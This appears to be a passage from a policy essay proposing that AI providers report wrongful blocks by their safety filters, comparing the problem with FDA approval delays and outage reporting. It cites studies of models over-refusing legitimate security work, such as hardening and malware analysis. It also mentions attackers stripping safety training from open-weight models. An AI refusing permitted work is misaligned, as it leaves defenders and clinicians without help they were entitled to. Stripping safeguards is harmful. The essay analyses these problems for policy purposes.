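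FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt told Congress that his agency could not find one hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page critical of the agency, quotes a former FDA official named Miller, whose supervisor agreed that a drug was safe and effective but refused to sign the approval because a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong.

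AI regulators could develop the same habit if they receive reports of misuse but none of wrongful blocks, because the reports would only give them reasons to ask for stricter filters.

The comparison with the FDA is imperfect because an AI provider loses business when it refuses customers, while the FDA has no sales to lose. Seidman also points out that the bias towards visible victims can work in the other direction, as when a country spends almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but little on mine safety. Blocked programmers complain in public under their own names, while the future victims of a biological weapon are as anonymous as the patients who went without a drug. A duty to report wrongful blocks is therefore easiest to defend alongside a duty to report misuse.

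### Unequal restrictions and missing data

Security teams complain more specifically that filters restrict them more than their opponents. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,390 real examples from a competition in which college teams defend computer networks. The models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. These rates may not hold for newer models, but they suggest that the tested models were reacting to vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated defender cannot rephrase a refused question as a person would.

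Attackers can get around the filters. Bianco writes that state-backed groups moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them, and that anyone can strip the safety training out of an open-weight model. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers described as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and a download doesn't show that anyone used a model for an attack.

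Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that this asymmetry stood out in the Hugging Face case. Willison called the case the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Diana Kelley of Noma Security accepted the filters but blamed the problem on incident responders having no verified way around them. That was an overstatement, since OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme, though it did not help teams that had not joined before an attack.

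Filters can still keep attackers from the strongest tools because, by Bianco's account, open-weight models have closed most but not all of the gap in reasoning ability. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm to defenders depends on how often filters block them, and no figure for that is available.

Drug regulation shows how such data could be used. Before approving a drug, regulators accept a small chance that a useless one will pass its trials by luck, normally 2.5%. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used figures on the harm done by each disease to calculate what that chance should be. The result was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By that calculation, the standard rule was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. Nobody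 outside the AI companies could attempt the same calculation for a filter, because it requires data on the harm from wrongful blocks as well as the harm from misuse.

### Pressure to weaken safeguards

The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that it would push providers to let dangerous requests through. The FDA's history supports this. In 1992, Congress gave the agency deadlines for reviewing drugs and made some of its funding depend on meeting them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had nearly seven times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and more than three times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind.

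Difficult cases may also take longer to review, which could explain part of the difference. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that faster approval might have done more good than harm. Even so, a rule that fined AI providers for each wrongful block, or forced them to restore access within a fixed time, could produce the same rushed decisions.

A duty only to report would be gentler, but it would still affect how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study in which identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. If publishing breaches makes companies guard data better, publishing wrongful blocks will probably make them loosen filters. That is partly the aim, but it is dangerous for subjects such as biological weapons, where one mistake could do more harm than any number of refused questions. For those subjects,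 a regulator could collect the number of wrongful blocks without publishing it or setting a target, and compare it with the number of dangerous requests the filter stopped. The risk of looser filters is a good reason to avoid fines and quotas, but it doesn't justify leaving wrongful blocks uncounted.

### Volume, secrecy and proof

A separate report on every block would overwhelm any regulator, but a quarterly table with a row for each of 20 user groups would add up to only 80 rows a year. Duplicate reporting is a more realistic burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents across 22 US federal agencies, and some of these overlap. A rule should therefore have AI providers report wrongful blocking through a channel they already use.

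Published figures could also help attackers. From a weekly table of block rates by subject, they could see when a filter had become looser and where to try next. They would learn very little from a single quarterly figure for all security teams. Attackers can already test a filter by sending it requests, although each attempt puts their account at risk. It seems sensible to give the regulator detailed figures and publish rounded ones some months later.

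Deciding which blocks were wrongful is harder. The FDA told Nelson's committee that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". But the FDA decided which drugs met that description, so its statement was close to a tautology, as Seidman notes. An AI provider that judged its own blocks could make the same kind of claim, because its own rules decide what counts as an error.

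Estimating wrongful blocking does not require proving every case, however. A random sample of blocks, or a test like the one Campbell and colleagues ran, is enough. Reviewers could also report how many blocks they disagreed about, which would give a range instead of a single figure.

### Substitutes and the freedom to refuse

Many blocked users can switch to another model. The FDA's defenders made the same argument about medicines. In 1973, Britain had two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that the United States did not, and Nelson and the FDA suggested that propranolol was a viable alternative. It was for many patients, but some people with asthma or heart failure could not safely take propranolol and might have been able to take the others. Seidman notes that further side effects of practolol and oxprenolol were discovered after Britain introduced them, so American patients also avoided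 some harm.

Switching can also defeat the purpose of the restriction. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that any accounting of drug regulation is incomplete if it ignores patients who turn to unsafe or ineffective treatments that the FDA does not control. Likewise, when an engineer moves to an open-weight model after a refusal, the provider can no longer monitor that use.

Substitute models may not remain available either. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, notes that American policymakers have proposed restricting or sanctioning Chinese open-weight models, the kind Hugging Face turned to. Wei is a former correspondent for Chinese state television and opposes the American position, but a security team planning its fallback still has to consider possible restrictions. Substitutes are a reason to ask little of a provider that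 refuses a student, but they don't help a doctor whose hospital software runs on one model.

Finally, a reporting duty would still let a provider, as a private company, choose what to serve. The provider would only have to report how often its filter departs from its own rules. In the United States, however, compulsory disclosure raises a constitutional problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring error counts would be legally safer than one requiring providers to explain which subjects they consider dangerous, though a provider might challenge both.

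### Three designs

Each design below draws on an industry described earlier. Event reports draw on telephone companies' practice, error-rate reports partly on electricity companies' reliability indices, and cut-off reports on California's power shutoffs.

| | Event reports | Error-rate reports | Cut-off reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers one | A single large loss of service caused by a safeguard | The end of each quarter | A deliberate decision to withdraw a model or block a whole subject |
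| Who files | The provider | The provider | The provider, or the agency that ordered the cut-off |
| Who judges "wrongful" | The provider at first; the regulator can check | Independent reviewers, from a sample | The regulator, which asks whether the danger justified the harm |
| What stays confidential | How the safeguard works and why it failed | Users' requests, and rates for very small groups | The method of attack the cut-off was meant to stop |

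#### Event reports and the user-minute threshold

An event report could use the American telephone threshold of 900,000 user-minutes and at least 30 minutes. Suppose a provider's fraud filter wrongly suspends 40,000 users for 24 hours:

40,000 × 1,440 = 57,600,000 user-minutes

57,600,000 ÷ 900,000 = 64

The suspension is 64 times the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. It passes the threshold after 22.5 minutes and becomes reportable after 30. But the same test misses almost every other kind of wrongful block. In the table below, the sizes of the security team and the firm are invented, as is the one minute in event 4.

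| Loss of service | User-minutes | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 users suspended for 24 hours | 57,600,000 | 6,400% |
| 10,000 scattered blocks of one minute, added up over a day | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Event 2: 12 security analysts blocked for six hours | 4,320 | 0.5% |
| Event 3: a firm of 20 people suspended for five days | 144,000 | 16% |
| Event 4: one doctor misses a warning for one minute | 1 | about 0.0001% |

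The scattered blocks never become reportable because each one ends 29 minutes short of the minimum duration. Even if a regulator added them together, they would take 90 days to reach the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. A single suspended account would take 625 days to reach it.

The threshold also treats similar mistakes very differently. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 40,000 suspensions in the example. If each ban had lasted 24 hours, the total would have been about 60 million user-minutes, but each day's roughly 232 bans would have added only about 334,000. Anthropic would have had nothing to report because it made the bans as separate decisions.

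A provider could exploit this by treating one faulty update as thousands of separate decisions, so a workable rule would add up all losses with the same cause over, say, 30 days. It would also have to cover losses that a provider describes as policy. Wei and Heim describe how companies didn't disclose breaches under state laws that exempted encrypted data, even when thieves had also taken the key.

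A provider should not have to decide whether a suspension was wrongful before reporting it. Within a day or two, it could report any sudden, large loss of access caused by a safeguard, and later withdraw the report if the suspended accounts turned out to belong to fraudsters. The regulator can use the number of suspensions reversed on appeal as a check, although a provider could keep that number low by making appeals difficult.

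#### Error rates by user group

Error-rate reports would capture the scattered mistakes. Suppose that verified security teams send 50,000 requests in a quarter and the filter blocks 2,000. Independent reviewers examine a random 400 of the blocked requests and find that 300 were legitimate, or 75%. The calculation then runs as follows:

Wrongful blocks ≈ 2,000 × 0.75 = 1,500

Legitimate requests ≈ 48,000 allowed + 1,500 wrongly blocked = 49,500

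False-positive rate ≈ 1,500 ÷ 49,500 = 3.0%

This assumes that all the requests the filter allowed were legitimate, which is close to true for verified teams. With a sample of 400, the result would normally vary by chance only between about 2.9% and 3.2%. Disagreements between reviewers would probably affect it more. The same provider might report an overall rate of 0.1%, so the separate figure shows that security teams are wrongly blocked about 30 times as often.

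The reviewers would have to follow confidentiality rules. The figures would omit customers with zero data retention and users who have not registered as members of a group, and might also omit hospitals that use a model through another company's software.

A provider can lower its reported rate of wrongful blocking without improving its safeguards. It can ban more subjects, so that blocks once counted as errors now follow the rules. It can also merge a badly served group into a larger one, or count a fallback as a success. The rate will also fall if the users blocked most often give up and leave. Publishing the rules would reveal the added bans, and publishing the total number of requests from each group would show whether users are leaving.

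Providers should not choose their own tests either. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without the FDA as a referee, cheap, poor drug trials would drive out careful, expensive ones. AI companies that picked their own harmless test questions would be similarly tempted to choose easy ones, since the company with the easiest questions would publish the lowest error rate. A regulator or standards body could set the questions and keep some secret so that providers could not train their filters on them.

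This is the most expensive of the three designs. It is also the most useful, because only it measures the ordinary mistakes that cause most wrongful blocking.

#### Justifying a cut-off

A cut-off report would cover decisions such as the June withdrawal of Fable 5. That withdrawal did not result from misjudging individual users, so an error rate would not describe it. The report would instead describe the danger, the number and kinds of users affected, the alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them, as a Californian utility must after a power shutoff. If a government ordered the cut-off, the agency should justify its claim of danger and the provider should supply the figures on users, since neither has both kinds of information.

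The provider should report after it has acted, so that reporting does not delay an urgent decision. It could give details of a bypass only to the regulator until the problem is fixed. A summary of the effect on customers rarely needs the same secrecy.

A reporting rule limited to withdrawals would not have covered Fable 5's broad biology filter, which was in place from launch. The easiest way to avoid reporting under such a rule is to impose the restriction before launch. The duty to report should therefore include whole subjects that a new model refuses from the start.

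A subject filter has no natural end, so the rule would also need fixed reporting dates, such as 30 days after the restriction begins and every 90 days after that. Otherwise a provider could delay its report indefinitely by calling the filter temporary. On that timetable, Anthropic would have filed one report on the biology filter before narrowing it.

As in California, the company would supply most of the evidence and could exaggerate the danger, so this design would record a company's reasons more reliably than it would identify an overcautious company.

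### A separate trigger for severe cases

None of these designs would reliably bring the cases in events 2 and 4 to a regulator's attention. The security team's case reaches less than 1% of the user-minute threshold. The withheld drug warning might appear in a quarterly table, but only if a reviewer happened to sample it, and then as one block among thousands. Small numbers of affected users are normal in emergency, health and security work, where one refused request can matter more than a million people losing a chatbot for a day. Isakov and colleagues found that the right balance between the two kinds of error changed greatly with the severity of the disease, which supports treating these uses differently.

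A severity trigger would apply regardless of the number of users. It could require a report when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request in one of these three fields and the block contributes to serious harm, or could have done so if someone had not stepped in. Event 4 would still be reportable, as a near miss, if a pharmacist caught the dangerous prescription in time. No report would be required when a nurse gets around a refusal by rewording a routine question.

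The hospital or security team would usually have to start the process, because the provider sees only a blocked request and not what followed. Relying on their reports alone would probably fail. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in the FDA's main safety database, and do so because the law requires it. A better rule would let the affected organisation send a short notice, then require the provider to add records within a few days showing which filter acted, why, and whether it had blocked similar requests elsewhere. The regulator, advised by a doctor or security specialist, would decide whether the block was wrongful.

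Fear of lawsuits could discourage both sides from reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Complete secrecy would hurt the patient in event 4, who needs the filter's logs to bring a claim. The law could protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to a court.

Attackers would also try to use this route by posing as a hospital with an emergency. A notice should therefore lead to a review by a person and never unlock a model automatically. Some false alarms would still take up reviewers' time. A provider might also dispute that a delay contributed to any harm, as it could in the Hugging Face case.

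The trigger also fails if nobody knows a block occurred. It would work in event 4 only if the provider marked the response as blocked and the medical software showed the doctor that marking. This warning might also prevent the injury.
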